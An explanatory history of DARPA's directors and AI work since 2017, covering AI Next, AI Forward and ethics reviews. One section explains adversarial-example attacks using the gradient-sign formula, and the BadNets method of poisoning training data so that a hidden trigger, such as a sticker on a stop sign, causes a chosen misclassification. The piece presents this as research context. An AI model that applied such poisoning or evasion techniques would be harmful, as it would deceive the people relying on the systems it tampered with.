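# DARPA's directors on artificial intelligence since 2017: Walker, Coleman, Tompkins and the 2025 change of leadership

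## What a DARPA director decides, and how the agency divides AI into three waves

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US military's agency for high-risk research. It has funded work on artificial intelligence since the 1960s, including expert systems, speech recognition and the desert races that gave self-driving cars their start. Its directors since 2017 have been Steven Walker, Victoria Coleman, Stefanie Tompkins and Stephen Winchell. A director controls less than the title suggests, which limits how far their public remarks on AI can explain where the money went.

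### An agency without laboratories

The Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) set up the agency in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. DARPA describes its mission as "to create and prevent technological surprise", so its job is to develop breakthroughs like Sputnik as well as to anticipate them. Congress gave it $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the President has requested $5.039 billion for 2027.

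DARPA has no laboratories and does none of the research itself, working mainly through contracts. In fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), companies received 62% of its research money and universities 18%. Its staff is small for its budget. When DARPA (2020) announced Coleman's swearing-in, it had about 210 government employees, roughly half of them program managers.

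A program manager is an expert, often from a university or a company, whom DARPA hires for three to five years to propose and run research programs. About a quarter of DARPA's program managers leave each year, by design. Program managers at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science, generally inherit existing programs and choose projects by a review panel's rankings. A DARPA manager starts new programs, may ignore peer review, sets milestones in advance and can quickly end a project that is not working. The Congressional Research Service also reports complaints that high turnover causes the agency to lose institutional memory, and that managers who recruit their own successors may keep drawing on the same network of researchers.

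Walker described DARPA to the Defense Writers Group (2019), a forum for defense reporters, as "a bottom-up place". He said the leadership names problem areas, and program managers look for ideas in their research communities, then try to persuade the director and deputy director to fund them. Tompkins told an interviewer for *On Point*, a column from AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, that her top priority was keeping DARPA from becoming "a top-down, overly structured organization".

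### What this leaves to the director

The Secretary of Defense chooses DARPA's director. Under a 2013 Department of Defense directive, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)*, the director prepares the annual budget estimates, sets investment priorities, allocates funds and decides which offices the agency has. The directive was due to expire in May 2023 unless the department renewed it.

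Although ideas at DARPA come from the bottom up, directors can veto projects. A program manager needs the agreement of both the director and the head of the relevant technical office to start or end a project. An early director, Eberhardt Rechtin, killed a "mechanical elephant" for transport in the jungles of Vietnam before Congress could find out about it, calling it a "damn fool" project.

But a veto gives a director only rough control over the agency's work. Tompkins said DARPA starts 40 to 50 new programs a year, or nearly one a week, across fields from biology to spacecraft. A director can turn some down, encourage others, and hire office heads who share a particular interest, but cannot design many of the programs.

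The rest of the job is largely public. The director testifies to Congress, explains the agency to researchers who might apply, and gives a scattered portfolio some broad themes. Walker set four "strategic imperatives": defending the homeland, deterring and defeating powerful adversaries, getting better at counterinsurgency and counterterrorism, and winning the technology race. He mentioned AI under the last of these, alongside biotechnology. DARPA published a very similar list as its strategic framework in 2019.

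A director's speech is therefore weak evidence of what DARPA funds. Projects typically run for three to five years, so a new director spends much of the first year or two describing a predecessor's choices. AI Next, the campaign of more than $2 billion that Walker announced in September 2018, included existing programs as well as new ones. Even a director's personal enthusiasm may come from work already under way. Tompkins called herself passionate about supply chains, then added that program managers were already working on them when she arrived. She may have been modest, but her account fits the way the agency hires.

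When a reporter asked for an update on AI Next in May 2019, Walker passed the question to his deputy, Peter Highnam, who gave most of the detailed answers on AI that day. Program announcements and budget documents are a better guide to spending than speeches, which are more useful as evidence of how the leadership argued for its budget and what kind of proposal it hoped to attract.

### Describe, recognize, explain

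DARPA's leaders have mostly made that case for AI by dividing the field into three waves. The scheme is usually credited to John Launchbury, who headed the Information Innovation Office (I2O), which runs much of the agency's AI and cybersecurity research. In May 2026, DARPA restored an older name for the office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (DARPA, 2026).

A 2016 blog post, *Three Waves of AI*, recounts a meeting at which Launchbury presented his scheme, although Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) dates it to 2017. Prabhakar, Walker's predecessor, also used the scheme in *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as director that divides AI into handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning and contextual adaptation. Walker then based a campaign on the three waves.

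In the first wave, experts write down what they know as rules and a program applies them. Highnam's favorite example was tax software such as TurboTax, which works through rules of the form "if A, then B". He told senators that people would have called this AI forty years earlier. Such programs reason well within a narrow field, but they do not learn and they handle uncertainty badly. Prabhakar illustrated the weakness with DARPA's 2004 race for driverless vehicles over 140 miles of dirt tracks. The vehicles followed their GPS waypoints accurately but missed obstacles or detected ones that were not there, and none finished. Five finished in 2005, after engineers added a probabilistic algorithm that learned the terrain from the incoming sensor data.

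That algorithm belongs to the second wave, in which engineers let a statistical model find patterns in data instead of writing the rules themselves. To build an image classifier, for example, they give a model many labeled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels. The model can then label new photographs. When it announced AI Next, DARPA (2018) said these systems need large amounts of good training data, do not adapt when conditions change, come with few guarantees of performance and cannot explain their results.

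The third wave is meant to remedy those weaknesses, and DARPA has always described it as something still to come. Prabhakar's example was a classifier that recognizes a cat and cites its fur, whiskers and claws as reasons, so that the user learns when to believe it. Highnam (2018) gave a military example, in which the system identifies a Russian tank and points to its rounded front fender. A third-wave system would also take account of its situation. Highnam wanted an answer "in context that's relevant to what I want to do now", and giving the same picture the same label every time won't always provide that. Walker emphasized people and machines working as partners, an ambition that goes back to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider's writing on "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960.

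Highnam reduced the scheme to three verbs: describe, recognize, explain. But the first two waves are defined by how engineers build a system, and the third by what the system can do. This makes large language models, the models behind chatbots, hard to classify. In DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks new directions* (2023), Matt Turek of I2O placed ChatGPT in the second wave and said he had not yet seen a successful example of the third. ChatGPT does fit the second wave by construction, since these models learn statistically from huge amounts of text. Yet a chatbot also adjusts its answers to the context a user supplies and will explain itself on request.

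If it falls outside the third wave, that is because the explanation must accurately describe how the system reached its decision, which is much harder to check than whether the explanation sounds sensible. DARPA still uses the old vocabulary. Its page on the later AI Forward initiative, *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, refers to pushing beyond "second-wave machine learning".

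### Brittleness: the panda and the stop sign

The agency's main complaint about the second wave was brittleness, meaning that trained systems tended to fail when their input differed, sometimes only slightly, from their training data. Highnam used two pictures to explain this to a Senate subcommittee on 12 March 2019, at a hearing where Walker did not testify. The transcript is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021).

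One picture was a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern laid over it. It still looked like a panda to the senators, but a classifier labeled it a gibbon with high certainty. The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also offered an explanation of why such a small change can have such a large effect.

The simplest classifier multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each number by at most a tiny amount ε does the most damage by raising every number that has a positive weight and lowering every number that has a negative one, each by ε. If the image contains n numbers and the average size of a weight is m, this moves the total by ε × m × n. No single change is visible, but with ε at 0.007 and 150,000 numbers in the image, the total shifts by about 1,050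 times m.

Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave in a sufficiently linear way for the same trick to work. The attacker calculates, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and then nudges it in that direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the pattern to add, x the image, y its correct label, θ the network's internal parameters and J the error that training is meant to reduce. ∇ₓ means the slope of that error as each number in the image changes. For the panda, ε was 0.007, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

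The pattern that Highnam called "noise" works because the attacker computes every part of it from the network. Random noise would mostly cancel itself out. On images of handwritten digits, with larger changes that still left the digits readable, the same method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. In 2014, researchers cut the error rate against this attack to 17.9% by also training the network on altered examples.

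The other picture showed a stop sign with a small yellow sticker, which a trained system read as a speed limit sign. Highnam asked the senators to think of autonomous vehicles, and of what an enemy could do with camouflage. He credited the pictures only to academic work, but this one closely matches an experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) that used a yellow Post-it note. If that is the source, the picture shows a mistake that the researchers had deliberately trained their network to make, rather than ordinary fragility.

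Gu and colleagues worried about the supply chain. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. A malicious supplier can add doctored examples to the training data so that the network behaves normally unless its input contains a secret trigger. Their own doctored network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary signs, so a customer who tested it on those would have noticed nothing. Even after they retrained it from American to Swedish signs, the trigger reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

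The distinction affects which research to fund. More robust training might protect a network that hasn't been tampered with from altered inputs like the panda image, but a buyer worried about a planted trigger needs ways to inspect the model or verify that its supplier can be trusted. Highnam's written testimony did list deceptive inputs and corrupted training data as separate threats.

In the most common case, which neither picture covers, the world has changed and nobody is attacking. In May, Highnam told the Defense Writers Group that using a trained system outside the conditions its engineers had tested was like prescribing a drug for an illness it was never approved to treat. Engineers had no established way to tell when such a system's performance began to slip, or to decide when to retrain it.

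### Directors and acting directors since 2017

DARPA's notice of Coleman's swearing-in incorrectly dates Walker's departure to January 2019. The year should be 2020, since Walker was still answering reporters' questions as director in May 2019.

- Steven Walker (acting): January to November 2017
- Steven Walker: November 2017 to January 2020
- Peter Highnam (acting): January to September 2020
- Victoria Coleman: September 2020 to January 2021
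- Peter Highnam (acting): January to March 2021
- Stefanie Tompkins: March 2021 to January 2025
- Rob McHenry (acting): January to May 2025
- Stephen Winchell: since May 2025

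## Walker, Highnam and Coleman, 2017 to early 2021: the AI Next campaign

Steven Walker had been DARPA's deputy director for about five years before he became director, and much of his work had been on hypersonic flight. When he met the Defense Writers Group (2018) on 1 March 2018, the reporters mostly asked about missiles and satellites. AI came up late, but his answers included most of the arguments he would make for AI Next six months later.

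Walker called second-wave systems "still very brittle" and said DARPA had programs to make them more robust. The agency was also funding early third-wave research, because existing systems failed "miserably" at adapting to change. He thought explanations would matter if a soldier was to trust a machine's advice in a decision.

He repeated the argument to a House subcommittee two weeks later. His written testimony, *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker* (2018), described a program called Explainable AI as central to DARPA's third-wave work. Its systems were supposed to explain their decisions, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and indicate how they would behave in future. The last goal is the hardest, because a system can plausibly explain one decision without helping anyone predict its next one.

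### Whether the United States was behind China

Walker also told the reporters that he did not think the United States was falling behind in AI. One of them objected that a chief executive, whose name is inaudible in the transcript, had been touring the country saying China was way ahead. Walker replied that he didn't know exactly what the executive had said. He explained that he meant DARPA was investing heavily in the next generation of AI and applying the current one where it made sense, and said he would put the country's efforts "up against anybody at this point".

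In this answer, Walker discussed American research spending and said little about what China had achieved. He expressed more concern about biology, where China was building a DNA database of its population, and noted China's reported $150 billion investment in electronics. He also agreed that a more comprehensive national approach to AI would make sense.

Other officials were more guarded. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2019, Representative Elise Stefanik recalled that Lisa Porter, a Pentagon research official, had said the United States kept a "slight lead" over China, mainly because the Defense Department had funded basic AI research for 40 years (*Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Request for Department of Defense Science and Technology*, 2020). Michael Brown, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, told the Senate Armed Services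 Committee that China probably had more patents and more investment in startups, while the United States had the better education system and was pioneering AI hardware. Walker and Brown could both have been right, since Walker was talking mainly about research and Brown was also talking about companies.

### What Walker announced

Walker announced AI Next on 7 September 2018, in his closing remarks at DARPA's 60th-anniversary symposium outside Washington. In the announcement, DARPA (2018) quoted his premise that machines lack contextual reasoning, so "their training must cover every eventuality", which is costly and "ultimately impossible". On that premise, gathering more examples cannot prepare a machine for everything that might happen on a battlefield, and researchers need machines that can recognize an unfamiliar situation and adjust to it. Models since trained on far more data than anyone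 was using in 2018 have been a hard test of that premise.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Walker gave the campaign three aims. DARPA would center its AI research on contextual reasoning, apply existing and emerging AI to urgent security problems, and study the inner workings of current systems so that engineers could guarantee their performance in military and safety-critical uses. He said DARPA would build on private-sector work but take on problems that were too risky for industry or offered too little short-term return.

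The technical work had five strands, which DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* page describes:

- **New capabilities:** using AI in other DARPA projects, from prosthetic limbs to the detection of faked images, and automating some of the Defense Department's paperwork.
- **Robust AI:** finding out how AI systems fail, by analysis and experiment, so that the military can rely on them in the field.
- **Adversarial AI:** protecting systems against deceptive inputs, corrupted training data and ordinary cyberattacks.
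- **High-performance AI:** getting more computation from less electricity, and more learning from fewer labeled examples. DARPA reported that an analog processor had run AI algorithms 1,000 times faster than the best digital ones, with 1,000 times the power efficiency.
- **Next-generation AI:** systems that can explain their actions and reason with common sense.

DARPA gave unusually concrete targets for the first strand, such as vetting a security clearance in a week and approving a software system for use in a day. But Peter Highnam, Walker's deputy, was cautious about office automation when he answered written questions from senators the following year. He replied that an auditor's knowledge of accounting rules and of the organization being audited was "well beyond current AI capabilities", and that the department should first automate routine steps and record how people handled the exceptions.

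Common sense was the more ambitious goal. In his written testimony, Highnam called it the "real breakthrough" still to come and described Machine Common Sense, a program DARPA had launched in October 2018 with two approaches. In one, researchers would build models that learned from experience, as very young children do, about objects, places and the intentions of others, and then test them against milestones from developmental psychology at three levels: predicting what should happen, learning from experience and solving problems. In the other, they would build a store of everyday knowledge, partly by having software read the web, and test it on questions the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had crowdsourced. Highnam said a battlefield assistant would need such knowledge because soldiers under stress would soon switch off one that interrupted them to state the obvious.

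### How much of the $2 billion was new

Reports of the campaign's size differ. DARPA announced "more than $2 billion" for new and existing programs. In his speech that day, Walker called it a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" covering all of the agency's AI investments. Harwell (2018) reported in the Washington Post article *Defense Department pledges billions toward artificial intelligence research* that up to $2 billion would go to new programs.

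"More than" and "almost" are probably two ways of rounding the same total. The Post's phrase "new programs" is harder to reconcile with DARPA's own wording and with the budget. A written answer to the Senate committee put DARPA's share of the 2020 request for major AI programs at $409 million. Five years at that rate comes to $2.045 billion, so AI Next looks like a single name for roughly everything DARPA expected to spend on AI over five years.

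Neither DARPA nor Walker said how much of the sum was new. The increase can't be calculated from the 2020 request without a comparable figure from before the campaign. Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Harwell that the announcement was "a massive deal" and the first time the United States had matched China's willingness to devote billions to AI. That reaction makes more sense if all the money was new.

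The program counts also suggest continuity. When the campaign was announced, DARPA was running more than 20 programs to advance AI and more than 60 that applied it, out of about 250. By March 2019 Highnam was reporting more than 24 advancing AI and more than 55 applying it. That May, he told the Defense Writers Group that DARPA had issued calls for ten AI-related programs since the announcement. If the agency was already starting 40 to 50 programs a year, the rate Tompkins later gave, those ten would be about a third of the new programs over those eight months, about the same as AI's share of the portfolio when the campaign was announced.

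### Highnam's part, and testimony credited to Walker

Walker ended his speech by crediting Highnam with leading the AI Next effort. Highnam had managed electronic warfare programs at DARPA, later directed the intelligence agencies' equivalent of DARPA, and returned as deputy director in February 2018. In 2020 he recalled that DARPA "really increased the focus on AI" when he came back. He disliked the term "AI" and said the "I" carried too much cultural baggage. He preferred to talk about "AI technologies" or computing systems.

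The official record of the Senate hearing of 12 March 2019 lists Highnam, Walker's deputy, as DARPA's witness. A Defense Department news story by Cronk, *DOD’s Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Outlined Before Senate*, mistakenly named Walker as the witness and attributed to him several remarks that the record prints under Highnam's name, including that it was "a great time to be at DARPA".

### Small awards in 90 days

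The campaign's clearest procedural change was AI Exploration, which DARPA had announced two months earlier, in July 2018. Researchers normally waited six to nine months between a DARPA call for proposals and a contract. Under AI Exploration, DARPA posted a topic, gave applicants 30 days to respond and made awards within another 60. Each award was worth up to $1 million and lasted about 18 months, long enough to find out whether an idea was feasible. DARPA could move this fast because it used "other transactions", agreements that Congress allows it to make outside the usual contracting rules.

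Highnam said companies were quickly hiring researchers away from universities, and he wanted a scheme fast enough to fit within a master's degree. Topics ranged from building the laws of physics into AI systems to electrodes that would recalibrate themselves as scar tissue formed around them. He described the scheme as a way to find out where the larger third-wave programs should go, since "we don't know what the third wave is going to look like yet".

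By the spring of 2019 DARPA had made 48 awards worth $45 million, an average of about $940,000, so most projects must have received close to the $1 million limit. On 1 May Highnam put the total at about $50 million. By July 2020 it had reached $120 million, from well over 600 proposals, which implies at least 120 awards, or very roughly one for every five proposals. The scheme, though popular, was a small part of AI Next.

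Universities received a relatively large share of DARPA's AI money even before these awards. In fiscal year 2018 they received 34% of it, while companies received 50%, including 14% for small businesses. By comparison, universities received 18% of DARPA's whole research budget two years later. Google, however, had announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyze drone footage with AI, after its employees protested. Some researchers told Harwell that they read AI Next as a message that others would do such work if Google would not.

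DARPA's own dealings with Google were friendlier. Walker took the agency's leadership to Google to exchange ideas, and the two organizations discussed a DARPA program on detecting forged images, speech and video. Highnam said DARPA was not paying Google for research because the company did not seem to need the money.

### Assured Autonomy: guarantees within limits

In one program, DARPA hoped to turn "robust" into something an engineer could check. A conventional autopilot follows control rules derived from physics. It is predictable but copes badly with conditions its designers left out. Adding a component that learns from data lets the vehicle adapt to more situations, but nobody fully understands how that component might fail. Highnam told senators that they would have to "think hard" before putting such a machine on the road or in the air.

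Assured Autonomy was designed to restore the guarantee while keeping some of the flexibility. Engineers first define an operating envelope, the range of conditions and behavior within which the vehicle must remain safe. They then build monitors into the system and use methods such as simulation and formal verification (mathematical proof that a design has a required property) to establish that it will stay inside those limits. The envelope is meant to be larger than the original autopilot's, but the guarantee does not extend beyond it.

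Walker said testing alone would not be enough. The military normally puts a new machine through many test points, and an autonomous system would need "almost an infinite number" of them. A proof can cover a whole class of situations at once if the mathematical model behind it is accurate, but that condition is hard to meet in the "uncertain environments" for which DARPA intended the program.

Other programs dealt with what happens after training data goes out of date. DARPA wanted systems that could monitor themselves and warn users when operating conditions were unlike those in training. It also wanted to cut the examples needed for retraining to a few hundred carefully chosen ones.

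Highnam brought up Assured Autonomy when a reporter asked what DARPA was doing about ethical standards for AI. The program addresses only part of that question, because it might guarantee that an armed drone stays within its flight limits, but not that the drone has chosen the right target or that sending it was justified.

### Walker on danger and lethal force

Walker was not very worried about AI escaping human control. He told the columnist David Ignatius on 6 December 2018 that AI was "a very fragile capability" and that the Defense Department did not yet see "machines doing anything by themselves". He said general AI was "a long way off", even in the third-wave research DARPA was funding. Asked about the dangers, he said, "It's not one of those things that keeps me up at night". The blog post *DARPA head on AI dangers* (pbokelly, 2018) reproduces these remarks from the Washington Post's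 report.

Walker's reassurance rested on how weak AI systems were. That was fair in 2018, but DARPA was spending heavily to remove those weaknesses, so the argument would lose force as the research succeeded. Fragile systems are also dangerous if people trust them too soon, and Walker's remarks on brittleness make clear that he understood this.

When discussing weapons, Walker distinguished between autonomy at rest and autonomy in motion, a distinction he had heard from someone else. Autonomy at rest is software that helps people decide faster. His example was DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found and repaired software flaws and exploited flaws in their opponents' code. Autonomy in motion covers robots and vehicles, such as Sea Hunter, a 132-foot uncrewed ship that DARPA handed to the Navy and that later sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back. Walker approved of both.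 However, whether a system moves is a poor guide to how much harm it can do, since software at rest can attack a network.

Walker said in 2018 that the tricky part was the decision to use lethal force. He said Pentagon policy was clear that no machine would be in charge of that decision, and he did not think the United States would ever change that. He overstated the policy, which set conditions for using autonomous weapons but did not ban them. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told senators the following year that a directive governed autonomy in weapons and set out what the department had to do before testing and fielding it. Walker did not think the policy was holding back American research, but he was unsure whether rival countries had a similar one.

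By May 2019 he was stating this as a personal view: "I still think the lethal decision is important for a human to make." Whether the person making that decision had to be aboard the vehicle was an open question.

DARPA was only beginning to organize its thinking on the ethics of AI. At its AI Colloquium in March 2019, which drew about 700 people, it held a two-hour session on the subject led by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Walker called it "one of the hits" of the event and said the agency was starting to "dip our toe in that water". DARPA's biology office already had a standing panel on ethical and legal questions for all of that office's programs. Highnam said there was no equivalent for AI yet and that the agency was still working out what it should be.

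### Highnam in charge, then Coleman

When Walker left for industry in January 2020, Highnam became acting director, and the pandemic soon took up much of his public attention. He told the Defense Writers Group (2020) on 30 July that DARPA's technical priorities for 2021 would not change greatly, although AI, electronics, space and several other fields would get more emphasis. By then, well over a third of the agency's programs used AI or were trying to advance it.

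When a reporter pressed Highnam to name the hard problem DARPA would take on next, he said it was "across the board". He said neural networks were widely used but still not robust, and that training and retraining them remained "a bit of a black art". He would not trust his life to an autonomous system's decisions without people or conventional controllers involved. This was an engineer's judgment about what the technology could do in 2020, which better technology could change, whereas Walker had defended human control as a matter of policy. Highnam expected further waves of AI after the third but did not know what they would be.

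Victoria Coleman, whose background was in AI and microelectronics, became director that September. She left in January 2021, the month the presidency changed hands, and later became the Air Force's chief scientist. She had very little time to redirect AI research. According to Highnam, work under a normal call for proposals posted on 1 August 2020 would not start until the second quarter of 2021, so a program opened on Coleman's first day would have started after she left. Only the 90-day awards could have gone from an idea to a contract during her term.

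DARPA later added a 2022 series of AI Exploration topics to its AI Next campaign page, but the page still described the five strands in almost the same words that Highnam had given the Senate in 2019. DARPA now lists the campaign as complete.

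## Tompkins, 2021 to January 2025: trustworthy AI, generative models and AI Forward

Stefanie Tompkins, a geologist and former Army intelligence officer, became director in March 2021. Brook reported in *Rapid Research* (2021) that she wrote her dissertation on the Moon's crust and once led a platoon in South Korea. According to GovConWire's *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins to Serve as a Keynote Speaker* (2022), she had worked at DARPA from June 2007 to January 2018. During that time she headed the Defense Sciences Office and was acting deputy director under Walker.

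Tompkins inherited Walker's AI Next campaign and at first described it much as he had. In *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter* (Tompkins, 2022), her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 6 April 2022, she said DARPA was working to realize the third wave of AI. By then the agency had made 244 AI Exploration awards on more than 37 topics, which had led to at least two significant research investments. That is a small number for awards meant to lead to larger programs, although some of the projects must still have been running.

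Her most specific point was that models companies had trained on large labeled collections failed when the military and intelligence agencies tried to use them, because military data is often noisy or damaged. It may come from a seized hard drive, a sensor unlike any commercial one, or people who did not want to be recorded. Models can therefore be brittle even when no one is attacking them.

DARPA responded with a program called Learning with Less Labeling. Its researchers hoped to train a system on one-millionth of the usual number of images, then adapt it to a new task with about 100 labeled examples instead of millions. By the time of her testimony, they had cut the labeled data a thousandfold, with a 10% loss in accuracy, and needed another thousandfold cut to reach their goal.

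### From one-third of programs to 70%

Tompkins counted more than 39 programs advancing AI and more than 60 applying it. If DARPA still had about 250 programs, as in 2018, the two groups together made up roughly 40% of them, up from about a third in 2019.

Eighteen months later the figure was much higher: Kathleen Fisher, the director of I2O, said in DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023) that roughly 70% of current programs involved AI "in some way or another". Her deputy, Matt Turek, gave the same number in March 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), he says that "probably something like 70 percent" of programs have some type of AI, machine learning or autonomy associated with them. The U.S. Department of Defense's news story, *DARPA Aims to Develop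 AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* (2024), left out the "probably".

The two figures measure different things. The earlier one covered programs that were advancing or applying AI. Turek's figure also covered autonomy, which can include a vehicle steered by conventional control rules, and his phrase "associated with" is broader than "applying".

DARPA also seems to have changed how it counted AI programs. Seventy percent of 250 programs is 175, about 75 more than Tompkins had counted in April 2022. At 40 to 50 new programs a year, DARPA would have started 60 to 75 in the eighteen months before Fisher spoke. New programs alone could explain the increase only if DARPA started about 75, all of them used AI, and none of the older AI programs ended. Some existing programs may have started using AI partway through, which would explain part of the gap.

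The increase, whatever its true size, was in the use of AI. DARPA says on its AI Forward page that more than 30 programs are exploring and advancing AI techniques, which suggests no growth since Tompkins counted more than 39.

### Tompkins on China and on misuse

Like Walker, Tompkins had to answer questions about whether the United States was falling behind. In remarks that GovConWire quoted in January 2022, she said there were "a lot of areas" of technology in which the country kept its lead. She was more careful about AI two years later. On 21 March 2024, she discussed its effects on society and the future of military technology at a Washington Post conference, recorded as *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins and Open AI's Anna Makanju* (The Washington Post, 2024). Five days later, *DARPA director cites U.S. advantages in AI race with China* (Mitchell, 2024) quoted her as saying "it's never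 as simple as ahead or behind". She acknowledged that the Chinese government had "vast data" on its citizens, but considered the separate roles of government and private companies an American strength.

She differed more from Walker on the dangers of AI. He had taken comfort from how fragile it was, whereas she worried about what people would do with it. When AFCEA asked her which technologies posed the greatest threat, she said the greatest threats arise where there is the greatest uncertainty, and gave the misuse of AI as her example. She was thinking of hostile states, but also of how AI might affect society and upset assumptions about the economy. In the same answer, she said AI promised "immense benefits".

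She doubted that anyone could predict these effects in detail. DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024) reports that at an event in July 2024 she recalled the people who had built ARPANET, the agency's forerunner of the internet. She thought they had foreseen a surprising amount, including online gaming, but had never imagined social media. She had also used the internet as an example in 2021, along with mustard gas, which led to chemotherapy. According to Brook, she believed then that no technology is inherently evil and that what matters is how people use it.

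### Reviewing a program's consequences

DARPA had no standing ethics panel for AI in 2019. Under Tompkins, it decided to review the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of all its programs, whether or not they used AI. She said the review was partly meant to give policymakers better information, because without it they tend to either simply enjoy a technology or ban it.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond who studies accidents in war, became DARPA's first ELSI visiting scholar in early 2024. On the podcast *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024), she said her main task was to create a standard assessment for every program, to be done while DARPA was still shaping the program and deciding how to measure its success.

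The assessment is a structured conversation. Crootof or an outside expert first learns what problem the program is meant to solve and how, then works with the program's staff to find issues that will come up during the research. A team developing a medical wearable, for instance, will eventually need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and it is cheaper to plan for that at the start.

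Next, they assume that the program succeeds completely. They ask who would deploy the technology, who would use it and whom it would affect. They then ask how it might change strategy, what countermeasures an enemy might develop and what training people would need. The conversation ends with recommendations, such as consulting DARPA's lawyers, bringing in people the technology would affect, or changing what counts as success. Crootof's example was to make a low price one of a program's targets, which could change who eventually gets to use the result.

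Her best evidence that this helps comes from an ELSI working group she served in for one DARPA program before she took the job. Without telling the group, DARPA had planned to compare research teams that received its advice with teams that did not. But the teams regarded the suggestions as good engineering and wanted to adopt them, so DARPA abandoned the comparison. The team that adopted the most suggestions was the only one to meet all its technical goals and go on to the next phase. That is encouraging, but a more capable team might also be readier to take advice, and the abandoned comparison could have separated the two explanations.

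The review cannot stop a program by itself, because it produces recommendations and the director decides what to fund. It can change a design before DARPA has spent much money on it. Researchers can also build in ways to record how operators make decisions, so someone can investigate later. But Crootof said that DARPA does not control how the military or anyone else uses what it develops. She thought DARPA's staff had moral responsibilities but not legal liability.

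She was also less inclined than Tompkins to say that a technology's danger depends only on how people use it. She said that a toaster and a gun can both be used as weapons, but that this is much easier with a gun, so design matters.

Crootof's interviewer asked whether a review could come early enough to question whether a program should exist. He gave the example of a $78 million DARPA project to develop more efficient AI chips, which China might see as a step in an arms race. Crootof said it could, and that the question was how much benefit and risk the program would add to what others were already doing. That standard makes it hard to object to research that a company or a rival country would probably do anyway.

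### AI Forward

Tompkins mostly spoke about consequences. Fisher and Turek, who spoke publicly for AI Forward, made the technical case for a new approach to AI. Turek told DefenseScoop in March 2023 that I2O had thought of the initiative before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

DARPA's *How to Create AI Tech We Can Trust* (2023), which introduces a talk by Fisher, gives her office's aim as AI that "we can trust with our lives and not be foolish to do so". Turek used almost the same words at CSIS a year later. The harder requirement is that the trust be justified, because people can come to trust a machine just because it sounds confident. In slides for researchers, DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), Turek and Fisher divided trust into three parts: the system operates competently, interacts appropriately with people, and behaves ethically.

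They did not expect companies to build such systems on their own. Turek told CSIS that the leading models learned from essentially everything on the internet, and that even the government's large collections of satellite images did not compare. Companies can start with uses where mistakes do little harm, such as summarizing documents, but the military may have to use AI where an enemy forces it to, including in life-and-death decisions. Some military equipment also has no connection to a distant data center.

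I2O also tried to avoid duplicating companies' work. In late 2023, a DARPA speaker told researchers, in answers the agency published, that the office did not plan to work on models that combine text with images, because industry soon would. It might instead work on models that handle information at several levels of secrecy, which matters more to the military. Fisher and Turek later reviewed predictions they had made that year. Companies had added images, video and outside databases to their models, as predicted, but had not found a way for a model to keep learning as new information arrived.

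The initiative had three research areas: theory, to establish what a given kind of system can and cannot do; engineering; and teamwork between people and machines. Turek explained the engineering area by comparison with bridges. An engineer who knows the load and the span can break the design into beams of known strength and be confident that the whole will hold. AI developers, he said, were in effect building a bridge, driving trucks over it to see whether it fell down, and starting again if it did.

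DARPA held two workshops in the summer of 2023, one online and one in Boston, with about 200 participants in total. Applicants answered questions about their expertise and the ideas they thought most important, and a panel of government AI experts chose 100 people for each workshop. The organizers did not allow observers, fearing that their presence would make the participants less engaged.

The participants began with prompts such as "Wouldn't it be great if", wrote their ideas on sticky notes and grouped similar ones together. Small groups then asked what each idea would require and what might make it impossible, while assigned critics looked for weaknesses. The process reduced about 800 ideas to 35, each written up as a three-page paper with a ten-minute video. The most popular themes were aligning AI with human intentions, describing social norms and values precisely enough for a machine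 to use, and defending against people who use those values as weapons.

Fisher said that three AI Exploration topics would follow, one more than planned. They were probably the three in the November 2024 slides: an "autonomous scientist", a set of realistic simulated people ("digital twins"), and Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT). FACT closely matches an idea from the workshops.

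FACT's researchers looked for ways to slow down a conversation with a language model so that the user thinks before accepting its answer. Studies have found that people tend to defer to computers, and Crootof, who took a close interest in the program, mentioned drivers who followed their navigation systems into the ocean. She compared FACT's aim to useful speed bumps. If the delays are too annoying, people will go back to a chatbot without them.

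According to Turek, researchers in DARPA's earlier Explainable AI program learned that people whose first experiences with a system went well tended to trust it too much afterward, and people with a bad start trusted it too little. He wondered whether a planned series of early encounters could teach users the right level of trust.

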